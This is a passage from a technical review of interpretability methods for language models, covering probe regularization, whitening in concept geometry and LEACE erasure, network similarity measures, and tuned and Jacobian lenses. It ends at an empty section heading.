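A study of medical questions suggests that the default penalty can also affect how well a probe transfers to new kinds of text. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to recognize whether an answer to an exam question was correct. They had a language model rewrite 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's wording, abbreviated clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four versions of the other 100.

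The main probe was logistic regression with scikit-learn's default of C = 1. A second probe, at the same layer, used the difference of means. The metric for both was the probability that the probe scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Moving from textbook prose to the other styles lowered this probability by an average of 0.095 for the logistic probe and 0.075 for the difference of means.

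Most of the advantage came from clinical notes, the style furthest from the training text, where the difference of means did better in all four models, by an average of 0.070. It did slightly worse on textbook prose. In a breakdown covering all the styles, the two methods were practically tied, at 0.724 for the difference of means and 0.721 for the logistic probe. The contrast between clinical notes and textbook prose was sharper when Mishra and colleagues read the hidden state at the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question. The difference of means then scored 0.685 on clinical notes, against 0.566 for the logistic probe, but 0.708 on textbook prose, against 0.780.

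Mishra and colleagues call the difference of means unregularized and suggest that the penalty in the logistic probe made it rely too heavily on the textbook style. The derivation above suggests the opposite. As C falls toward zero and the penalty grows, the direction of a logistic probe on the same features approaches the difference of means. Its score on clinical notes must therefore eventually rise to match that of the difference of means, although it might fall on the way. With 800 training examples and 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, a default penalty of 1/800 may have been too weak to stop the probe from using low-variance directions that happened to separate the textbook examples but behaved differently in clinical notes.

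Mishra and colleagues fitted the logistic probe only at C = 1, so they can't distinguish these explanations. They could do so by refitting it at C = 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and plotting the clinical-note score against C. This might also reveal a setting that beats both of the probes they tried. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the default penalty and the difference of means performed within one percentage point of each other on average, while the tuned penalty performed at least three points better than either.

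## Inverse covariances in concept geometry, concept erasure and network comparison

A least-squares probe multiplies by the inverse of a covariance matrix, so its direction can depend heavily on the directions in which the data vary least. Researchers also use this inverse, or its square root, to define the angle between two concepts, to delete a concept from hidden states, and to measure how similar two networks are. In these uses, there may be no prediction error to reveal a problem with the inverse.

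All of them rely on whitening. For vectors with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, whitening subtracts μ and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance. This divides the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation, so every direction ends up with variance 1.

Suppose there are two directions, with variances 1 and 0.0001. Whitening leaves the first coordinate alone and multiplies the second by 100. The vectors (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) are about one degree apart before whitening. Afterwards they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), at a right angle. If an error of 0.01 turns the second vector into (1, 0), the whitened angle falls to 45 degrees. Adding a ridge term λ to both variances before whitening gives everything in between:

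| λ | Magnification of the second direction relative to the first | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90° |
| 0.0001 | 71 | 71° |
| 0.01 | 10 | 11° |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6° |
| No whitening | 1 | 1.1° |

The covariance is usually estimated from a sample, which adds another source of error. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates all have a true variance of 1. With 8,000 examples, the estimated variances along the sample's principal directions range from about 0.08 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. Whitening then magnifies the direction with the smallest estimated variance 3.5 times, purely because of chance. With fewer examples than dimensions, some estimated variances are exactly zero, so the inverse doesn't exist. *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices* (2025), which extends the law to pairs of datasets, notes that whitening-based methods can't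 be used in that case.

### An inner product for concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which angles between concept directions are meaningful. A model's output depends on the final hidden state h only through its inner product with each token's unembedding vector w. If we multiply every w by an invertible matrix A and every h by the inverse transpose of A, the logits stay the same but the angles between the w's can change, so training gives no reason to prefer ordinary angles.

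They proposed that concepts which can vary freely should be perpendicular. English→French and male→female are such a pair, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. They also assumed that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. These conditions narrow down the inner product but leave as many free positive numbers as the hidden state has dimensions, 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. They set them all to 1, which gives

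⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance of the token rows. This "causal inner product" is the ordinary inner product after whitening.

Σ has no sampling error here because it is computed from the whole vocabulary. However, it counts every token equally, and weighting tokens by frequency would give a different Σ. The concept directions are less certain, since each is an average over a limited list of word pairs, and Σ⁻¹ magnifies their errors in low-variance directions.

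In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts. For all but one (thing→part), word pairs left out of the estimate lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs. Most pairs of concepts had nearly perpendicular directions. They also added Σ⁻¹g, where g is the male→female direction, to the hidden state after "Long live the". This changed the model's prediction from "king" to "queen" without changing its preference between "King" and "king".

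The steering result looks like independent confirmation, but it is largely the same calculation. Logits are linear in the final hidden state, so adding αΣ⁻¹g changes the gap between the logits of tokens s and t by

α (w_s − w_t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ g

which is α times the causal inner product of the token difference with g. "King" and "king" keep their gap exactly when their difference is perpendicular to g.

They also found that the inner product of the French→Spanish direction with the hidden state separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. This result would hold under any other estimate of the covariance Σ, because Σ affects only the length of that direction.

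### Hierarchies and random controls

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to categories with no natural opposite, such as "animal". They reported that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and that sibling categories form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in higher dimensions). They estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Google's Gemma model.

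The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong and at the conference ICLR, reports running the same code on categories that shouldn't show this structure. Joy and sadness are opposites, so joy words should have negative values on the sadness axis, but they were spread around zero. Made-up categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") also gave perpendicular directions and simplices. Real animal categories still gave them when a random matrix replaced the unembedding.

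A vocabulary of six letters shows why. If the hidden state has at least six dimensions, whitening can make the six token vectors perpendicular and equally long. Group "a", "b" and "c" into an arbitrary category and represent it by the average of its members, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). The step from there to "a" is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). The inner product of the two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so they are perpendicular. The same happens for any subcategory of any category, even when the grouping is meaningless.

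Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. The measured cosines are evidence of learned structure only if they are clearly smaller than that. Simplices are no more informative, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a few others.

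This also weakens the earlier LLaMA-2 result, since near-zero inner products between unrelated concepts would be expected by chance. The exceptions, which clustered among verb concepts and among language pairs, seem more informative, but shared words can also produce them. If token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, "German word minus French word" and "Spanish word minus French word" have a cosine of ½ whenever the French word is the same. Shared words less easily explain why capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French→Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French and Spanish follow similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all its nouns.

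Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the critique. A reader commenting under the LessWrong post questions both the original plot and the critique's random controls. The commenter argues that mammal words help determine both the animal and mammal directions, so a plot of mammal words against those two axes would look much the same for any set of words. On this view, the original plot was not a real test, and the random controls were bound to reproduce it.

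None of this shows that models lack hierarchical structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses word statistics to predict that successive principal components of word embeddings split a taxonomy into coarse branches first, then finer ones. The same pattern appears in language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchy is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular directions, which seems right on current evidence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. If any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the chosen inner product.

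### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Researchers also use whitening to remove a concept from hidden states and test whether the model's performance drops. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state, or equivalently, the hidden state has zero covariance with the labels. Of the many edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. Its general form whitens the hidden state, finds the part in the subspace that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

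For a yes/no concept, let c be the covariance between hidden state and label, which points along the difference of class means. The formula then reduces to

h_new = h − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Σ⁻¹c is the least-squares probe, so LEACE uses that probe to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts a proportional amount of the difference of means. Replacing Σ with Σ + λI keeps the covariance between h_new and the label at exactly zero on the fitting data for every λ, but changes how much the edit disturbs the rest of the representation. As λ grows, the formula approaches an orthogonal projection that removes the difference of means.

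That disturbance can be large enough to change the conclusion. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE and SAL, an older method that does not whiten, to erase part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models, and compared the resulting loss in bits per byte.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
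| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE and SAL both did far more harm than removing random directions, so both support the finding that these models rely on part of speech. The size of the effect depends on the method, with SAL raising the loss 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE across the seven models. Not all of that difference is due to whitening, since SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean.

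In BERT, the layer where part of speech seemed to matter most depended on the erasure method. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a probe, removes its direction and repeats. After 20 rounds, it had removed 360 dimensions without completely erasing part of speech. Its damage peaked at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its greatest effect at layer 11. Layer 11 is the better supported answer, because removing hundreds of dimensions harms much besides the concept.

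A cutoff on singular values has a different tradeoff from λ. LEACE's public code computes the covariance between the whitened hidden states and the labels, then discards its singular values below a tolerance the user can set. A higher tolerance preserves more of the hidden state but can leave weak correlations with the concept intact. A yes/no concept has only one such singular value, so the code removes either all of the correlation or none of it.

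*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example with no tolerance. The concept is a vector with as many coordinates as the representation, and the covariance matrix between the two is invertible. Exact LEACE must then set the entire representation to zero, even though some of the covariances are small. Covariances in a finite sample are almost never exactly zero, so a researcher erasing a concept with many coordinates needs some cutoff.

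Erasers that work without labels need a similar setting. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) describes removing the top principal components from embeddings of a trilingual document collection. After one component was removed, a linear classifier still detected the unwanted attribute with a score of 0.906, where 0.5 is chance. Removing two lowered the score to 0.634 and improved document search. The averages of three languages span two dimensions, which probably explains why removing one component wasn't enough. In a collection of US Supreme Court opinions, removing more components helped but never came close to LEACE fitted with the true labels.

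Some leaks do not depend on any of these settings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that after LEACE has erased an attribute overall, the attribute can remain predictable within each category of a task. For example, if the average representation of women differs from that of men in one direction among nurses and in the opposite direction among surgeons, the overall averages can be equal, in which case LEACE removes nothing at any value of λ.

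### Shrinkage and what it assumes

The LEACE formula assumes that Σ is known. LEACE's lead author, posting as norabelrose (2023), in *Use shrinkage for (cross-)covariance estimation*, wrote that the public code had adopted shrinkage to make the estimate robust to small samples. A shrinkage estimator mixes the sample covariance S with a simpler target. In the best known version, by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, the target is the identity matrix I multiplied by the average variance m:

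Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ) S + ρ m I

Apart from an overall scale, this is the ridge term again, with λ = ρm/(1 − ρ). A formula computes ρ from the data, with more shrinkage for smaller samples, so nobody has to choose λ by hand. EleutherAI's README for the code, *Least-Squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, introduces the fitting and erasing tools without mentioning shrinkage or the tolerance, so a user can easily apply both without knowing it.

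The first version posted by norabelrose squares each entry of S instead of squaring the matrix, as the formula requires. For standardized features this makes ρ equal to 1, which discards every correlation between features. The code soon switched to another formula without this error. The new formula does not assume normally distributed data and is asymptotically optimal as the sample size and the number of dimensions grow.

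"Optimal" here means minimizing the total squared error in the entries of Σ, which does not guarantee a good inverse. In the two-direction example, with 200 examples, the newer formula gives a ρ of about 1 percent. This raises the quiet direction's variance from 0.0001 to 0.0051, an error too small to matter in Σ, but it cuts that direction's magnification under whitening from 100 to 14. The angle between the two example vectors drops from 90 to 16 degrees. Yet the variance needed little correction, since 200 examples would determine it to within about 10 percent. The optimality result is for high dimensions and does not cover the two-direction example, but hidden states have the same mixture of very loud and very quiet directions.

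The usual formulas also assume independent examples, but hidden states from neighboring tokens in the same text are correlated. If 10,000 tokens contain only as much information as a few hundred separate texts, which is possible, a formula that uses n = 10,000 will shrink too little.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes another drawback of shrinkage precise. Researchers sometimes run INLP until probes fail and report the number of rounds as the number of dimensions a concept occupies. Suppose the label is the sign of S, and N is independent noise. If the two features are S and N, one round removes everything that predicts the label. If they are S + N and N, the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Removing that direction by an ordinary perpendicular projection leaves their sum, S + 2N, which still predicts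 the label, so INLP needs a second round. The count rises from one to two, although both pairs of features contain the same information. In simulations with large samples, INLP took one round on the unmixed features in all 20 runs, and at least two rounds on each of five mixtures in all 20.

The count is the same in both versions if the projection instead uses the exact covariance to define "perpendicular" and any penalty on the probe changes along with the coordinates. Shrinking the covariance toward the identity or putting a floor on small variances generally makes the counts differ, because a change of coordinates turns the identity into some other matrix. Researchers therefore have to choose between an estimate that is stable in small samples and one that doesn't depend on the model's coordinates.

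### Comparing two networks

The same choice separates the standard measures of similarity between networks. A researcher runs the same texts or images through two networks and collects centered hidden states X and Y. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the direction in X and the direction in Y whose coordinates correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. This is equivalent to whitening both sets first, so the result stays the same after any invertible linear transformation of either set. But CCA also gives a direction with a ten-thousandth of the largest variance as much weight as the direction with the most. With more dimensions than examples, it will usually find perfect correlations between any two networks.

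SVCCA discards the low-variance directions before running CCA. By default, the software library documented in Spectre's *Comparator Svcca* keeps enough directions for 99 percent of the variance, then averages only five canonical correlations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does no whitening.

One formula covers them all. Let a₁, a₂, … be the variances along the principal directions of X and b₁, b₂, … those of Y, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the corresponding patterns of values across the examples, scaled to length 1. The similarity is

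Σ f(aᵢ) f(bⱼ) (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ f(aᵢ)² · Σ f(bⱼ)²)

and the measures differ only in the weight f. Suppose both networks have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and share either the loud pattern or the quiet one, with no other overlap.

| Measure | Weight f(a) | Only loud pattern shared | Only quiet pattern shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ridge CCA, λ = 0.0001 | a/(a + λ) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
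| Ridge CCA, λ = 0.01 | a/(a + λ) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SVCCA, 99 percent | 1 if kept, 0 if not | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CKA | a | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that ridge CCA, suitably normalized, has CCA and CKA as its two extremes. Linear regression belongs to the same family and fully whitens one network's representations but not the other's.

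Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the weights by showing that CCA and CKA measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many decoding tasks. In the ridge version, we choose a random target value for every example, fit a ridge probe to each network and take the inner product of the two sets of predictions. Each probe keeps a fraction a/(a + λ) of the target along each pattern, so averaging over random targets gives the numerator of the formula. CCA therefore compares unpenalized probes, and CKA compares probes with an extremely strong penalty.

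Kornblith and colleagues found consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random starting weights when they used CKA, but not when they used CCA, SVCCA or regression. The claim that separate training runs produce matching layers is therefore well supported for high-variance directions, but not when every direction gets equal weight. Low-variance directions might hold noise or real differences between the networks, and CCA can't distinguish the two. Plotting ridge CCA against λ would at least show how far the agreement extends into the low-variance directions.

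A researcher who only wants to know whether two sets of hidden states share any signal may not need to whiten them. *Distribution of singular values in large sample cross-covariance matrices* derives the singular values that chance alone would produce in the unwhitened matrix XᵀY. Comparing the observed singular values with the chance values can often reveal a shared signal, even when there are more dimensions than examples.

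## Fitted lenses and the averaging that defines them

A fitted lens drops the logit lens's assumption that every layer uses the last layer's format. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix meant to convert it to that format, then proceeds as the logit lens does. The two best-known fitted lenses are the tuned lens, which trains the matrix to predict the model's output, and the Jacobian lens, which averages many measurements of how small changes in the hidden state affect later hidden states. Both regularize, although neither has an obvious regularization strength λ for the user to choose.

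### The tuned lens and its pull toward the identity

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, gave each layer an affine map, which multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The vector b represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A corrects for changes in format between layers. Belrose and colleagues fit both by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones.

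In Pythia 12B, A has about 26 million entries per layer, so its starting point and the length of training matter. A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training stops after 250 steps, with a step size that falls steadily to zero. Belrose and colleagues also limit the length of each gradient to 1 and apply a weight decay of 10⁻³.

Stopping early has the same effect here as in the filter factor for gradient descent, except that the fit starts from the identity instead of zero. With a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, the map after k steps, along each principal direction of the hidden states, would be

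f × (best-fitting map) + (1 − f) × (identity)

where f is that filter factor. Where the hidden states vary a lot, f soon reaches 1. Where they vary little, f stays near 0 and A remains close to the identity. The tuned lens uses a different loss and adds momentum, so the formula is only a guide, but the preference has the same cause. Weight decay can strengthen it, depending on what the program stores. The public tuned-lens code stores the difference A − I, so the decay pulls A toward the identity and not toward zero.

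Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of this preference in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's token vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. Without b, the two lenses gave almost the same readings. Since b is the same for every input, the tuned lens predicted better there only by shifting every reading toward the same tokens. The comparison doesn't show whether the identity was the best map for those layers or whether training just left the map there. Training for longer, or from a different starting matrix, would help distinguish the two explanations.

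Another way to keep A close to the identity is to write it as the identity plus a matrix of rank r, as Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) do in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*. In GPT-2 Small, a rank-64 lens predicted the output nearly as well as a full-rank one, with average KL divergences of 0.600 and 0.543 from the model's own predictions. Yet the two lenses agreed on the top token only 70 percent of the time, and 57 percent at the earliest layer. Rank alone can't explain this, because a rank-384 lens that predicted as well as the full-rank one still agreed with it only 79 percent of the time. Lenses that predict the model's output about equally well can therefore give different readings of the same intermediate state.

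When Pettyjohn and colleagues cut the trained full-rank map down to rank 64, the final-layer divergence rose by 54 percent. A lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7 percent of the full-rank lens's divergence, so it must have learned a different map from the truncated one.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the training objective with a measurement of how fast each number in the final hidden state, at position t or some later position t′, changes when one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes very slightly. The rates for every pair of numbers form a Jacobian, a square matrix with as many rows as the hidden state has numbers. In practice, the researchers compute it by backpropagation, which also supplies gradients in training.

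They then average the Jacobians over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

where norm is the model's final normalization. Setting J to the identity gives back the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is a token's lens vector, and its inner product with h gives that token's score before normalization. Because averaging is linear, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains, this vector is also the steepest steering direction for the average context. Among small steps of equal length, it raises the token's average score the most.

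The average is meant to separate what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say from what it leads the model to say in one particular text. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers.

They also compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found this concept more reliably than the other two on all six. On one prompt it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from early on. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept also changed the model's output about twice as much on the multi-step questions. The ranking reversed for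 next-token prediction, where the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network. Choosing a lens by how well it predicts the output would therefore have favored the tuned lens, which was worst at finding intermediate concepts.

### What survives the average

The Jacobian lens has no penalty, but averaging suppresses some directions much as a penalty would. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove which ones. For a direction v of length 1, the strength with which the lens responds is

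‖Jv‖ = a × ρ_lag × ρ_context

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final hidden states. The factor ρ_lag is the fraction of that effect that remains after averaging over token distances within each text, and ρ_context is the fraction that then remains after averaging over texts. Both lie between 0 and 1. The leading singular direction of J maximizes the product of these three factors, so its effect is large, steady across token distances, and consistent across texts.

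Suppose a push along one direction has an effect of size 10, but the effect often reverses from one text to the next, so that ρ_lag is 0.5 and ρ_context is 0.1. Its strength in the lens is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Another direction has an effect of size 2 and fractions of 0.9 and 0.8, so its strength is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. The product of the two fractions acts as a filter factor that depends on the consistency of the effect instead of the size of a singular value. The researcher sets it by choosing the texts and the range of token distances.

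The ordinary lens gives every distance the same weight, which is also a choice. Ostrow and colleagues describe a family of lenses whose weights oscillate with distance at a frequency ω, and the ordinary lens is the case ω = 0. In small transformers trained to track several hidden variables, changing ω changed which variable dominated the lens. They suggest that higher frequencies could reveal information that changes from word to word, such as syntax.

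Averaging can also produce a matrix that resembles none of the matrices that went into it. Take

[1, 0]
[0, 0.01]

and the same matrix with its diagonal entries exchanged. Each stretches one direction 100 times as much as the other, but their average stretches both by 0.505. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this and find that, in four open models, the average Jacobian's singular values differ visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

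In the same four models, they tested the lens's leading 50 directions on texts not used to fit it. These directions had larger, steadier and more consistent effects than random ones, as the theory predicts. The test covered one layer per model, one range of distances and one fitting dataset.

A concept's absence from the lens is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it, because the concept may have strong effects that depend on context. A direction's strength in the lens also doesn't measure how much the hidden states vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the direction's share of the variance can be arbitrarily small or large. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the concepts they extract with the lens account for at most 10 percent of the variance.

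### Average slopes and least squares

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) relate the Jacobian lens to regression. Let f(h) be the average of the final hidden states from the current position onward, treated as a function of h. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

average Jacobian = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

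The right-hand side is the least-squares map from h to f(h), so under this assumption the lens would be the best linear predictor of the later states.

Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, since a few of their numbers can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For example, suppose h is a single number and f(h) = h³. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is 1 or −1 in 99 percent of cases and 10 or −10 in the rest, with both signs equally likely, the average slope is about 6, but the least-squares slope is about 51 because the rare large values dominate the regression.

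The two groups agree about the mathematics. Yan and colleagues derive the extra term that appears when h isn't Gaussian, and add a separate error for the curvature that no linear map can capture. In Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with distance from the output. The least-squares interpretation is therefore most plausible near the last layers, where the logit lens already works fairly well.

Even where the two maps agree in theory, they are estimated differently. A regression estimates the slope using Σ⁻¹, which amplifies errors, as it did in the birth-year probes. Backpropagation computes each slope directly, without an inverse.

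The inverse comes back in an extension that Gurnee and colleagues made for words of several tokens, such as "blackmail", for which the ordinary lens can show only "black". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word, and averaged the hidden states just before it would appear. The vector for word w is

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is that average, μ is the overall average and λ is a small ridge term. They justify the formula with Stein's lemma, while noting that its assumptions don't hold exactly. This "template lens" did about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts and much better on longer ones. It also inherited a fault of the tuned lens, sometimes showing the answer too early, and a few words turned up near the top in many unrelated texts. Gurnee and colleagues simply removed those words from the list. Comparing several values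 of λ would show whether the penalty had anything to do with either fault.

### The texts can decide which token comes first

If consistency across contexts determines what survives the averaging, the choice of contexts should change the reading. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fitting lenses to texts in different languages and applying them to the same hidden states. One prompt asked, in Chinese, for the UK's capital. From a single hidden state in Qwen3.5-9B, the Jacobian lens fitted to English texts gave "London", while the one fitted to Chinese texts gave "伦敦", the Chinese for London.

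The comparisons used 80 or 90 prompts each and four layers in each model. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two lenses ranked different tokens first. Each lens used 100 texts except where the table lists 300.

| Lenses compared | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 100 | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Ministral-3-8B, English and English | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
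| Ministral-3-8B, Chinese and Chinese | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 80 | 66 | 51 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese, 300 texts | 79 | 61 | 54 | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 80 | 78 | 50 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English, Jacobian and ridge | 92 | 62 | 49 | 49 |

The same-language rows are the control. They compare lenses fitted to separate sets of texts, so they show how much sampling alone changes the top token. The differences between languages are far larger, and tripling the number of texts hardly reduces them. A bigger corpus in the same language won't remove these differences, because each lens is a stable estimate of a different average. The last row compares a Jacobian lens with a map fitted by ridge regression to the same English texts. Changing only the method changed the top token on about half the prompts or more.

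The language of the tokens in a lens's readings therefore can't settle which language a model does its intermediate work in without further evidence, such as interventions. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, most of the top tokens across the layers were in Latin script with the English lens and in Chinese script with the Chinese one, though this split was less common with 300 texts. This weakens the argument of Gurnee and colleagues, who took English tokens in the readings of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model does this work in English.

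The English and Chinese lenses often give readings that share a meaning even when the words differ. He and colleagues split each token's unembedding row into a few learned features and found the one that contributed most to the top token's score. When the two lenses gave different top tokens, this feature was the same in 44 percent of cases in Qwen and about 60 percent in Ministral.

In Anthropic's own checks, Gurnee and colleagues varied other parts of the method by trying different target layers, holding the attention patterns fixed, considering only later tokens, and replacing the mean with the median. The scores for finding intermediate concepts changed little. A Jacobian lens fitted on only ten texts already beat the other two lenses. These checks support the claim that the method finds intermediate concepts. They don't conflict with the language results, because two lenses can succeed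 equally often overall and still produce different tokens for the same state.

### Extreme positions and the GPT-2 test

A plain average can also depend heavily on a few extreme cases. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in nine contexts and lowers it by 20 in the tenth, the mean effect is −1.1 and the median is 1. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. They rebuilt the lens using only the largest Jacobians and counted in how many combinations of layer and position a required concept appeared among the top ten tokens.

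| Position pairs kept | Average of six tasks | Multilingual | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| Largest 50 percent | 18.6 | 38.5 | 15.6 |
| Largest 20 percent | 22.1 | 48.4 | 16.4 |
| Largest 10 percent | 22.0 | 47.4 | 15.8 |
| Largest 1 percent | 16.5 | 31.6 | 13.3 |

Yan and colleagues recommend keeping 10 to 20 percent, a new cutoff that they chose using the same tasks that show the improvement. Results on the multi-step questions were slightly worse at every cutoff, so the best setting depends on what the researcher wants to find.

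The first few positions need special care because models can give the first token an extremely long hidden state, as Cancedda found in LLaMA-2. An amateur researcher tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small by measuring how highly it ranked the model's own next token. In the early layers, the typical rank improved from about 8,300 to 1,900 when the average skipped the first 16 positions, and to 400 when it skipped the first 32. In Sonnet 4.5, however, Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from skipping the first several tokens.

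The Jacobian lens still performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small, whichever of these settings the researcher used. In GPT-2 Medium, it performed worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. Fitting the GPT-2 Small lens to 150 texts instead of 30 made no real difference. The researcher had also checked the code by setting J to the identity, which reproduced the logit lens exactly.

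Truncating J then raised the lens's score but removed the information that distinguished one prompt from another. When the researcher kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J and set the rest to zero, the lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 test prompts, it produced only nine distinct top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that always proposes common tokens can score well because they are often the right answer. The remaining entries came from two coordinates in which GPT-2's hidden states are known to be unusually large.

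The Jacobian lens's poor next-token predictions are not strong evidence against it, since it was also the worst of the three lenses at this task in Sonnet 4.5. Its predictions of later tokens are stronger evidence against it, because it is supposed to capture effects on future output. At the one layer tested in GPT-2 Small, it was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens further on. However, the experiment didn't look for intermediate concepts, and models as small as GPT-2 may have few of them.

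A replication on a larger model was more favorable. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses Anthropic invited from outside experts, includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda and two students built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts, leaving out the first four tokens of each because their hidden states had such large norms. They reproduced several of the findings and also found that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

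### Swapping two concepts

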